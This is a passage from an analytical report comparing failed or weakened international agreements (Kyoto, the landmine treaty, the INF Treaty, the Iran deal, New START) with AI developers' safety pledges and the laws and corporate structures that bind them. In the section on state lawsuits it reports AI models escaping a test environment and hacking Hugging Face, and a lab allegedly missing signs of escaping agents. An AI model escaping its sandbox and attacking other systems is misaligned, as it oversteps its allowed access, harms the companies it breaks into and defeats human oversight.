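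Unlike Canada, Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol, but they let their targets expire. Both had said in December 2010, a year before Canada's announcement, that they would take no target for the second period, which began in 2013. Japan argued, much as Canada did later, that a deal without the largest emitters was unfair and ineffective. All three countries therefore seem to have responded to the same weakness, which the American refusal in 2001 had made much worse.

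The protocol had excellent compliance but very little control over global emissions. The countries that stayed bound by their first-period targets met them, although some had to buy credits and others met theirs easily because Soviet industry had collapsed. The second period, from 2013 to 2020, set targets mainly for European countries and Australia, which produced well under a fifth of the world's emissions. The amendment that created this period did not take legal effect until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

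It is hard to say how much of this the American refusal caused. Even if the United States had joined, Kyoto would have set no limits on China's fast-growing emissions. The 2015 Paris agreement let countries choose their own targets, which removed the problem of essential members by requiring less of everyone. Melnick and Smith call its design flexible but "very shallow".

### Russia's neighbours and the landmine treaty

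The landmine treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, storing or transferring mines that a person can set off by stepping on or touching them. More than 160 states had joined and none had left by 18 March 2025, when the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five had given formal notice by August, and the last of them stopped being bound by the treaty in February 2026.

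All five share a border with Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used landmines extensively in Ukraine. They were reacting to Russia, not to a broken promise by another member. A developer might similarly abandon a safety pledge because of a rival that never signed it, even if every other signatory had kept it.

A shared fear of Russia explains most of the close timing. Finnish leaders had been openly discussing withdrawal since late 2024, months before their neighbours' joint statement, though the statement probably still encouraged withdrawal by spreading the criticism. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, which suggests that the threat left governments some choice. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and remote, while Finland's runs for more than 1,300 kilometres.

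Ukraine had the strongest case for leaving but could not lawfully do so, because the treaty binds a state at war until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine declared it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for, and several members objected. The drafters had good reason to stop armies from abandoning the ban just when they wanted to lay mines. But because of this rule, Ukraine probably breached the treaty when it might otherwise have left openly, as Helfer's argument about safety valves would predict.

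No state outside the region left in 2025, and the Marshall Islands joined. Most members have little reason to reconsider, because a country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whether or not Finland stores mines. The treaty relies on general disapproval of landmines to influence states that never joined. The withdrawals could still weaken that disapproval, but it is too early to tell whether they have.

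### How often international organisations die

These four cases can't show how common failure is. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
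|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It showed no activity for more than ten years | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or became part of one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

The reason the few remaining organisations ended is unknown. Another organisation took over in almost half of the 561 cases, and only about a fifth of the organisations ended without formally handing on their work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted fewer closures, largely because they left out organisations with successors.

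The organisations that died had lasted 23 years on average, and about half died within 20 years of their founding. About 5% of existing organisations died in the 1980s, compared with 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study covering 1815 to 2016, names outside shocks as a leading cause. A war or depression can both drive members out of an organisation and kill it, so when an organisation dies after members leave, their leaving may not be the cause.

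Some kinds of organisation survive shocks much better than others. Of the 47 that existed when the First World War began, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 16 that did not survive it. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations, such as those that set common standards for post or telegraphs, ended, but both security organisations did. The survivors had twice as many members on average, but size may not have protected them, since a useful organisation also attracts more members. An international body that agreed on methods for testing AI models might last longer than one that limited their release, partly because its members would have to give up less.

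Survival alone is a low standard for judging an international organisation. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 that aimed for free trade among their members. Gray compared the members' actual trade with the amount a standard statistical model would predict from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors.

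| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Active, and members trade at least as much as predicted | About 52% |
| "Zombie" | Active, but members trade less than predicted | About 38% |
| Dead | A standard yearbook lists it as inactive or omits it | About 10% |

Gray rated the organisations year by year, and some moved between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and held its next full meeting in 2012. Gray thinks organisations stay alive when they can attract good staff and let them act independently of member governments.

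The trade measure is fairly crude, because members may trade little due to war or poor roads, and an organisation may be useful in other ways. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but became, according to one view Gray cites, Africa's most effective peacekeeping organisation. Still, if close to 38% of surviving regimes do so little, a survival rate greatly overstates how many hold their members to the original promise. Kyoto after 2012 was much like the organisations Gray calls zombies.

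### Why famous failures are poor evidence

People remember the League of Nations because it failed before a world war, but they rarely discuss organisations that lost a member and carried on. Suppose that 1,000 agreements each lose a member and 100 of them then collapse. If historians write about 90% of the collapses but only 5% of the survivals, readers will know of 90 collapses and 45 survivals. Two-thirds of the cases they know will be collapses, although the true rate is 10%.

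Historians seem to have an unusual sample. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022) identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, about 13% of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organisation's death, including deaths that came long afterwards for unrelated reasons.

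A departure can end an organisation if the member was essential. Germany left the international commissions for the Elbe and Oder rivers in 1936, and both commissions ended. Both rivers flow through Germany, so the remaining members had little to manage. Such cases are too few for firm statistical conclusions. An early draft of *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reported that an organisation was significantly more likely to end as a larger share of its members left. The published version found no significant effect.

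Part of the explanation may be one alliance, the Central Treaty Organization, which lost three-quarters of its members and ended in 1979. The published study excluded it and one other small organisation because an organisation with fewer than three members counts as dead by definition. If one or two cases can affect a result this much, the published finding of no effect also deserves some caution.

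The reassuring statistics also have a selection problem, because they cover only organisations with offices and staff. The naval treaties had neither, and Kyoto and the landmine treaty are sets of rules, not organisations. Even the League counts as replaced by the United Nations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, so a study that excludes replacements would not treat it as dead. The pledges that AI companies have signed are more like the naval treaties than the Universal Postal Union. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research by Schmidt that found withdrawals from treaties had mixed effects on how long the treaties lasted.

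## Arms control agreements undone by cheating or a broken return promise

Some states stay in an agreement and cheat, unlike Japan, which left the naval treaty openly. An agreement can also fail when one side keeps its promise and the other withdraws what it offered in return. That kind of failure is usually public from the first day, so the two sides argue mostly about blame.

| Agreement | Main promise | What went wrong | Status in December 2026 |
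|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | The Soviet Union secretly made them | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No American or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The US accused Russia of building one, then left | Ended in August 2019 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea freezes its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors | American deliveries ran late, and North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
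| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran limits its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | The US left and restored its sanctions, and Iran later exceeded the limits | Defunct; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | No more than 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each for the US and Russia | Inspections stopped, and Russia suspended its participation | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

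### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans its members from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The United States expected to lose little by accepting these terms, because President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

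The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people and could make anthrax, plague and smallpox agents by the ton. Estimates for the whole programme, including military laboratories, reach about 60,000 people. The government could hide a programme this large partly because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment.

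In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States publicly voiced its suspicions the following year, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible. Even a fatal accident beside a military site wasn't enough to prove a breach while the Soviet government controlled the evidence. The question remained open until the early 1990s, when a team of American and Russian researchers mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

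Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, rather than from an inspection. The British and American governments then confronted Soviet leaders in private because they didn't want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev or endanger other arms talks. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

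Alibek said he believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. If his account is true, the lack of inspections made it easier for the Soviet Union both to cheat and to justify cheating to its own staff. Kaplow argues that before a treaty has any record, states use its design to judge how well others will comply, and that when violations are hard to detect, weak inspections lead them to expect more cheating. In 1999, for instance, American senators who opposed a ban on nuclear tests argued that it would barely constrain other countries because nobody could verify compliance.

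No member has left the convention over the Soviet breach, and it now has almost 190 members. Kaplow includes biological weapons among the areas where states may show restraint in return for restraint by others. But most members probably didn't want these weapons anyway, and a state that fears a germ attack gains more from vaccines and conventional or nuclear forces than from germ weapons of its own. Leaving would also have looked like announcing a plan to build them. The timing helped too, because the full truth came out as the Soviet Union was collapsing and a new government could blame the old one.

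The breach did more damage to later attempts at verification. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years without reaching Russia's military laboratories. Members then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the whole treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. In recent reports, the United States accuses Russia of still running an offensive programme. Russia denies this, and the convention gives other members no good way to find out who is right.

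### Years of argument over one missile

The INF Treaty had much stronger checks at first. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each inspected the other's sites. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, after which each side relied on satellites and spies.

American officials say that in the late 2000s Russia began testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly disguised the tests. He said Russia first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then flew it from a mobile launcher, but for less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile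 ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but it didn't name the missile until 2017 and kept most of its evidence secret. Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's launch container and gave a maximum range of 480 kilometres. American officials didn't attend, because seeing the container wouldn't show how far the missile could fly.

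Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, chiefly by installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers held only defensive interceptors. NATO's foreign ministers supported the American finding against Russia in December 2018. This helped the American case, but the ministers represented American allies and were hardly neutral.

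In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile using a launcher from the same family as the one in Romania that Russia had complained about. The Pentagon said the two systems were different. That may well be correct, but the test made Russia's complaint easier to believe.

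If Russia was cheating, the treaty restrained only the United States, so leaving made some sense. But leaving also freed Russia to openly build as many of these missiles as it liked. President Trump had another reason to leave, which he mentioned when he announced the decision. China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the range it banned. He would have been tempted to leave anyway, and the breach may have given him a justification.

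A developer that accuses a rival of breaking an AI agreement could face the same difficulty if its evidence comes from a leak or its own confidential research. The rival can deny the charge and accuse the developer in return, leaving everyone else to guess who is right.

### North Korea and a return promise that ran late

In October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and to stop building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and steps towards normal political and economic relations. Inspectors monitored the freeze, which held for eight years.

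The American side of the deal went less well. Opponents took control of Congress weeks after the signing and funded the oil grudgingly, so shipments often arrived late. Washington kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors in August 2002, when one reactor should have been nearly finished.

North Korea, meanwhile, was secretly acquiring centrifuges to enrich uranium, which can be used instead of plutonium to make a bomb. The framework set detailed limits only on plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. That made it hard to argue that the framework allowed the secret work.

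American diplomats confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002 and said its officials had admitted to it. North Korea then denied this. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

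Both sides failed to keep their promises, but it is unclear from the dates which failure caused the other. North Korea may have started enriching uranium as insurance against an unreliable partner, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb. The American accusation was also uncertain at the time. In 2007, an intelligence official told the Senate that he had only moderate confidence that the enrichment programme still existed. North Korea settled that question in 2010 by showing visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

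Stopping the oil shipments punished North Korea for a small, uncertain enrichment programme but removed its main reason to keep a large, visible plutonium programme frozen. Suppose, as an invented example, that foreign aid is worth 10 to North Korea, enriching uranium is worth 3 and restarting plutonium production is worth 5. If North Korea does both, the United States ends all the aid. If North Korea only enriches uranium, the United States can either end all the aid or withdraw aid worth 4. Ending all of it would leave North Korea with no aid to lose by restarting plutonium production. Withdrawing 4 would outweigh the gain from enrichment and still leave aid worth 6, which is more than North Korea would gain by restarting plutonium production.

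| North Korea's choice | If any breach ends all aid | If enrichment alone ends part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both promises | 10 | 10 |
| Enrich uranium only | 3 | 9 |
| Enrich uranium and restart plutonium | 8 | 8 |

The all-or-nothing threat is the better deterrent, because North Korea's best payoff from cheating is 8, compared with 9 under the partial response. Once North Korea has started enriching, though, the all-or-nothing threat makes matters worse, because restarting plutonium production raises its payoff from 3 to 8, whereas under the partial response restarting would lower its payoff by 1. The United States would have done best to threaten the all-or-nothing response and carry out the partial one, but a partner that foresees this won't believe the threat.

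### Iran before and after the American exit

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had some of the strictest checks of any arms agreement. In March 2018 the IAEA, the UN agency that inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran was keeping its commitments and that inspectors had reached every place they needed to visit. The United States left the deal two months later. The agency's head confirmed the next day that Iran was still complying, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). In his address, Trump objected that the deal would lift its limits on enrichment after 10 to 15 years, but he didn't claim that Iran was breaking it.

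The American government was therefore rejecting terms that an earlier one had accepted. The deal was not a treaty and had no withdrawal clause, so whether this was an exit or a breach depends on how binding the original promise was. Either way, the United States had restored its sanctions by November 2018, and Iran's oil sales fell sharply.

Iran kept to the limits for about another year. In May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel to get around the American sanctions, but Iran said it didn't work. Iran then broke the deal in steps, most of which it announced. The US Institute of Peace (USIP), a body funded by Congress, keeps a list of the steps.

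| Date | What Iran did | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed the stockpile limit, then enriched uranium to 4.5% | 300 kg, enriched to 3.67% |
| September 2019 | Began to use advanced centrifuges for enrichment | First-generation machines only |
| November 2019 | Enriched uranium at its underground Fordo site | No enrichment there until 2031 |
| January 2020 | Stopped recognising any limit on centrifuges | About 5,000 |
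| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Made uranium metal and ended short-notice inspections | No metal until 2031; such inspections permitted |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 3.67% |

A weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90%, and the later stages of enrichment go faster than the early ones. USIP notes that none of Iran's steps posed an immediate threat by itself and that Iran could reverse each one quickly. Iran was trying to pressure Europe while keeping the option of returning to compliance. But the Europeans warned that Iran's research on advanced centrifuges had irreversible consequences, since its engineers would keep the knowledge they gained.

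Iranian officials denied that these were breaches. They cited paragraph 36 of the deal, which sets out what a party may do if the dispute procedure doesn't resolve its complaint about another party's performance. In effect, they said Iran's commitment was conditional and the condition had not been met. They had a fair point about the American sanctions, which blocked Iran from exporting its surplus uranium. But the Arms Control Association's *The Impact* points out that Iran could have diluted the surplus and stayed under the limit, so it chose the first breach. It is also hard to see how enriching uranium to 60% made up for lost oil sales, except by serving as a threat.

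The three European parties wanted to restore the deal and bring the United States back. They triggered its dispute procedure in January 2020 and held months of talks in the following years. Iran rejected two compromise offers in 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025), and by September 2025 held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium. The statement gives only the European side, with very little about the American exit.

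On 28 August 2025, the Europeans triggered snapback, a mechanism in the deal's UN resolution. Once a party complains of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. A veto in the Council usually protects the accused, as it would have protected the Soviet Union over biological weapons, but under snapback a veto can only stop the Council from continuing the relief. No veto was needed on 19 September, because only four of the fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained, as the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records. The sanctions returned eight days later.

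Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued that the Europeans had no right to invoke the deal because they had in practice left it, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. The United States had lost to a similar argument in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected. The Europeans had formally stayed in the deal, which probably explains much of their success.

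By then, Israel and the United States had turned to force, bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had still not let inspectors back into those sites in November 2026, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where that uranium is now. The IAEA can't conclude that Iran has kept it for peaceful uses, but that is not the same as finding that Iran has diverted it. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

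### Do partners trust the United States less?

Iranian officials have said repeatedly that the 2018 exit taught them not to rely on American promises. Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader at the time, reminded Iranians that he had warned from the beginning against trusting the United States. When talks resumed in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American negotiators replied that one president couldn't bind the next. In November 2026, Iran, Russia and China made full inspections depend partly on "credible guarantees" against further attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

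North Korea drew a similar lesson from Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and was bombed by NATO in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry said Western promises to Libya had been a trick to disarm the country before an invasion.

There are good reasons to discount such statements. A government that doesn't want to disarm, or that wants more in return, gains from complaining about its partner's record. Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore in June 2018, only five weeks after the United States left the Iran deal, and signed a statement about denuclearisation. Iran itself returned to negotiations with the Americans in 2021 and again in 2025. This behaviour is consistent with Press's view that leaders judge one another by present power and interests. Iran stayed in the deal while it hoped for European money and started breaking its terms when the money didn't come.

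That explains the timing of Iran's breaches quite well, but it doesn't explain the demand for guarantees. A country that cared only about the value of the current offer would have asked for more sanctions relief. Iran also wanted assurance that the relief would last, so it evidently thought another American exit was likely. It may have based that view as much on current American politics as on the events of 2018. The record seems to have affected what these governments asked for more than whether they would talk.

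### New START's quiet end

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, broke down in stages. Both countries met its limits by February 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though the two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 because he would not admit American inspectors during the confrontation over Ukraine.

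The American government then became less sure of what Russia was doing. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. That wording leaves it unclear whether Russia broke the treaty's central promise.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament in February 2026 that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Both governments made such a promise when the 1972 missile agreement expired in 1977, but only Russia did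 in 2026. Without inspections, neither country can easily count the warheads on the other's missiles, so a wrong estimate by either one could end the restraint.

Nothing binding has replaced the treaty. The United States wants China to join any new one, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the association's head, calls the promise "useful but woefully insufficient". He points out that the five main nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without any tangible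 results on disarmament. Kimball campaigns for disarmament, but he is right that no negotiations have begun.

### Finding a breach and answering it

The time between a breach and a public accusation varied enormously.

| Conduct | When it began | First public accusation | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Before the treaty took effect in 1975 | 1980, about Sverdlovsk only | An accident, then a defector |
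| Russia's disputed missile | Late 2000s | 2014 | American intelligence |
| North Korean enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 | American intelligence |
| Iran's excess uranium | July 2019 | July 2019 | Iran's own announcement and UN inspectors |

Iran announced its breaches because it wanted others to react, so inspectors don't deserve all the credit for how quickly the breaches became known. But inspectors could measure what Iran was doing. In November 2019 they found that it held 131.5 tons of heavy water, which is used in some reactors, when the limit was 130. Nobody could have measured Biopreparat's anthrax that way. Rules about quantities at declared sites are much easier to check than rules about the purpose of a laboratory, and promises about AI models could be of either kind.

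It was clear in each of these cases which state was responsible. The dispute was over whether its conduct broke the rule and whether another state's breach excused it. Independent inspectors helped establish whether a rule had been broken. Because the IAEA had confirmed Iran's compliance, the United States couldn't persuade the other parties to leave with it in 2018. The INF Treaty no longer had inspectors when the missile dispute began, so other governments had to choose whose intelligence to believe. Inspectors couldn't settle whether a breach was excused, because that depends on what each side thought it was owed.

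The hardest part was responding in proportion to a violation. The Europeans could restore all the UN sanctions or none, and they waited more than five years after triggering the dispute procedure to restore them. By then, Iran had passed every limit in the deal, and the sanctions couldn't restore any of those limits. The United States responded to one type of Russian missile by ending the whole INF Treaty. A smaller response had worked in 2016, when Iran briftly exceeded its heavy-water limit. The other parties let it store the excess until it found a buyer, and the deal continued.

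## How the promises of firms differ from those of states

An AI company is subject to courts and regulators, so in principle an outsider can force it to keep a safety promise. No court could order the United States to stay in the Iran deal or Russia to admit inspectors. But companies are harder to bind in other ways. Their owners can sell them, investors can push out managers who give up too much profit, and competition law limits what rivals may promise one another.

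| Question | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Who can compel it to perform? | Courts and regulators, if a law or contract covers the promise | Usually nobody, unless it has accepted a court's authority |
| Who can change the promise? | Its managers, often without anyone's consent | The government of the day, sometimes with the legislature |
| How long does the promiser last? | Often only a decade or two | Usually generations |
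| What does leaving cost? | Little for a pledge, damages for a contract | A notice period and some lost cooperation |
| What can outsiders see? | What it publishes, plus internal records if a court demands them | Public debates and laws, but rarely secret programmes |

No law or contract covers the whole Seoul pledge. A large customer could make part of it binding by writing the promised tests into its purchase contract, which would make the developer liable for damages if it skipped them. States occasionally accept outside judges too, as members of the World Trade Organization do, but a state that loses a case there can keep breaking the rule and put up with retaliation.

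Investigators can also get more information from a company than from a state. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The IAEA has no comparable power over Iran, which has kept the agency's inspectors out of the bombed sites.

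Companies disappear much faster than states. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) found that about half of the companies listed on American stock markets disappear within roughly ten years, most often through a merger. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia took over its treaties, so a government was still accountable for the biological weapons programme. When a company disappears, nobody has to take over its voluntary pledges. Inflection, one of the six Seoul signatories missing from METR's survey, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

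### When the law holds a company to its own words

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a developer advertised that outside experts test all its models and then released an untested one, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive, even if no contract mentioned the tests. It would have more trouble acting on a pledge made to governments at a summit, because few customers have heard of such pledges. Deception law is also much less useful against a company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it, because that company has usually deceived nobody.

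The FTC's remedies are also slow. It usually answers a first deception with an order to stop, without a fine. Facebook paid nothing in 2011 when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money, and customers can't sue under the federal law themselves.

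U.S. states can sue firms for misleading the public about safety. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably affect its conduct more than fines of up to $2,500 per violation, although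 violations can add up.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was also written specifically for safety promises. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must not make materially false statements about whether it is following the framework. The law therefore makes a company's own policy legally binding, but the company still decides what the policy contains.

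If a company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise but not an ambiguous one, its lawyers will prefer the ambiguous one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law also didn't cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because its incident rules mostly concern deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe. Bonta sued under an older law on unfair business practices instead. Employees might reveal breaches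 that regulators can't see, but late amendments narrowed the group that SB 53 protects for doing so (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

The EU Code of Practice works differently, because the duties behind it come from the EU AI Act and apply whether or not a company signs. The first list of about two dozen signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

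The European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. Meta, which refused to sign, has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions. Refusing to sign therefore frees a firm from much less than refusing to join a purely voluntary pledge would.

| Law | What it holds a company to | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Claims that could mislead consumers | Usually no fine for a first deception |
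| California's SB 53 | Its own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties that the code spells out | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026. A developer with revenue of $70 billion could owe up to $2.1 billion, which might change a decision about a release. But the Commission might not impose such a fine on an American company during a trade dispute.

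### Trusts, foundations and founders

Some developers have also tried to bind themselves through their corporate structure. OpenAI's original structure gave a nonprofit board control of the company and no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned valuable equity. Two of the three remaining directors who had fired him resigned. The board had accused Altman of lacking candour, so this wasn't a clean test of a safety promise. But it showed that a board with full legal authority can be forced to back down by people able to take the company's staff and money elsewhere.

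OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, let the plan proceed only after OpenAI made promises to them. In safety decisions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and a committee of the foundation can stop a release. OpenAI can't drop these promises as easily as ones made in a blog post, because the attorneys general can hold it to them. At the time, though, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

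OpenAI's new company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance investors' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. This protects directors who want to keep an expensive promise, since investors would struggle to win a lawsuit against them, but it puts little pressure on directors who want to break one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and judges will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

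Anthropic added a further control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can't directly dismiss the chief executive or anyone else at Anthropic, as a company spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

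The trust has been slow to use even this power. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority, but one of them left in May. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston then counted three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. The trust agreement was still private, so outsiders couldn't check when shareholders could override the trustees.

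Kingston also worries that the trustees know more about foreign policy and economics than about the risk of losing control of an AI system. They would find it hard to judge whether a new model had met the company's own safety conditions, and would have to rely on outside experts or on the executives they are supposed to oversee.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The same day, Amodei made a new promise that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces the promise.

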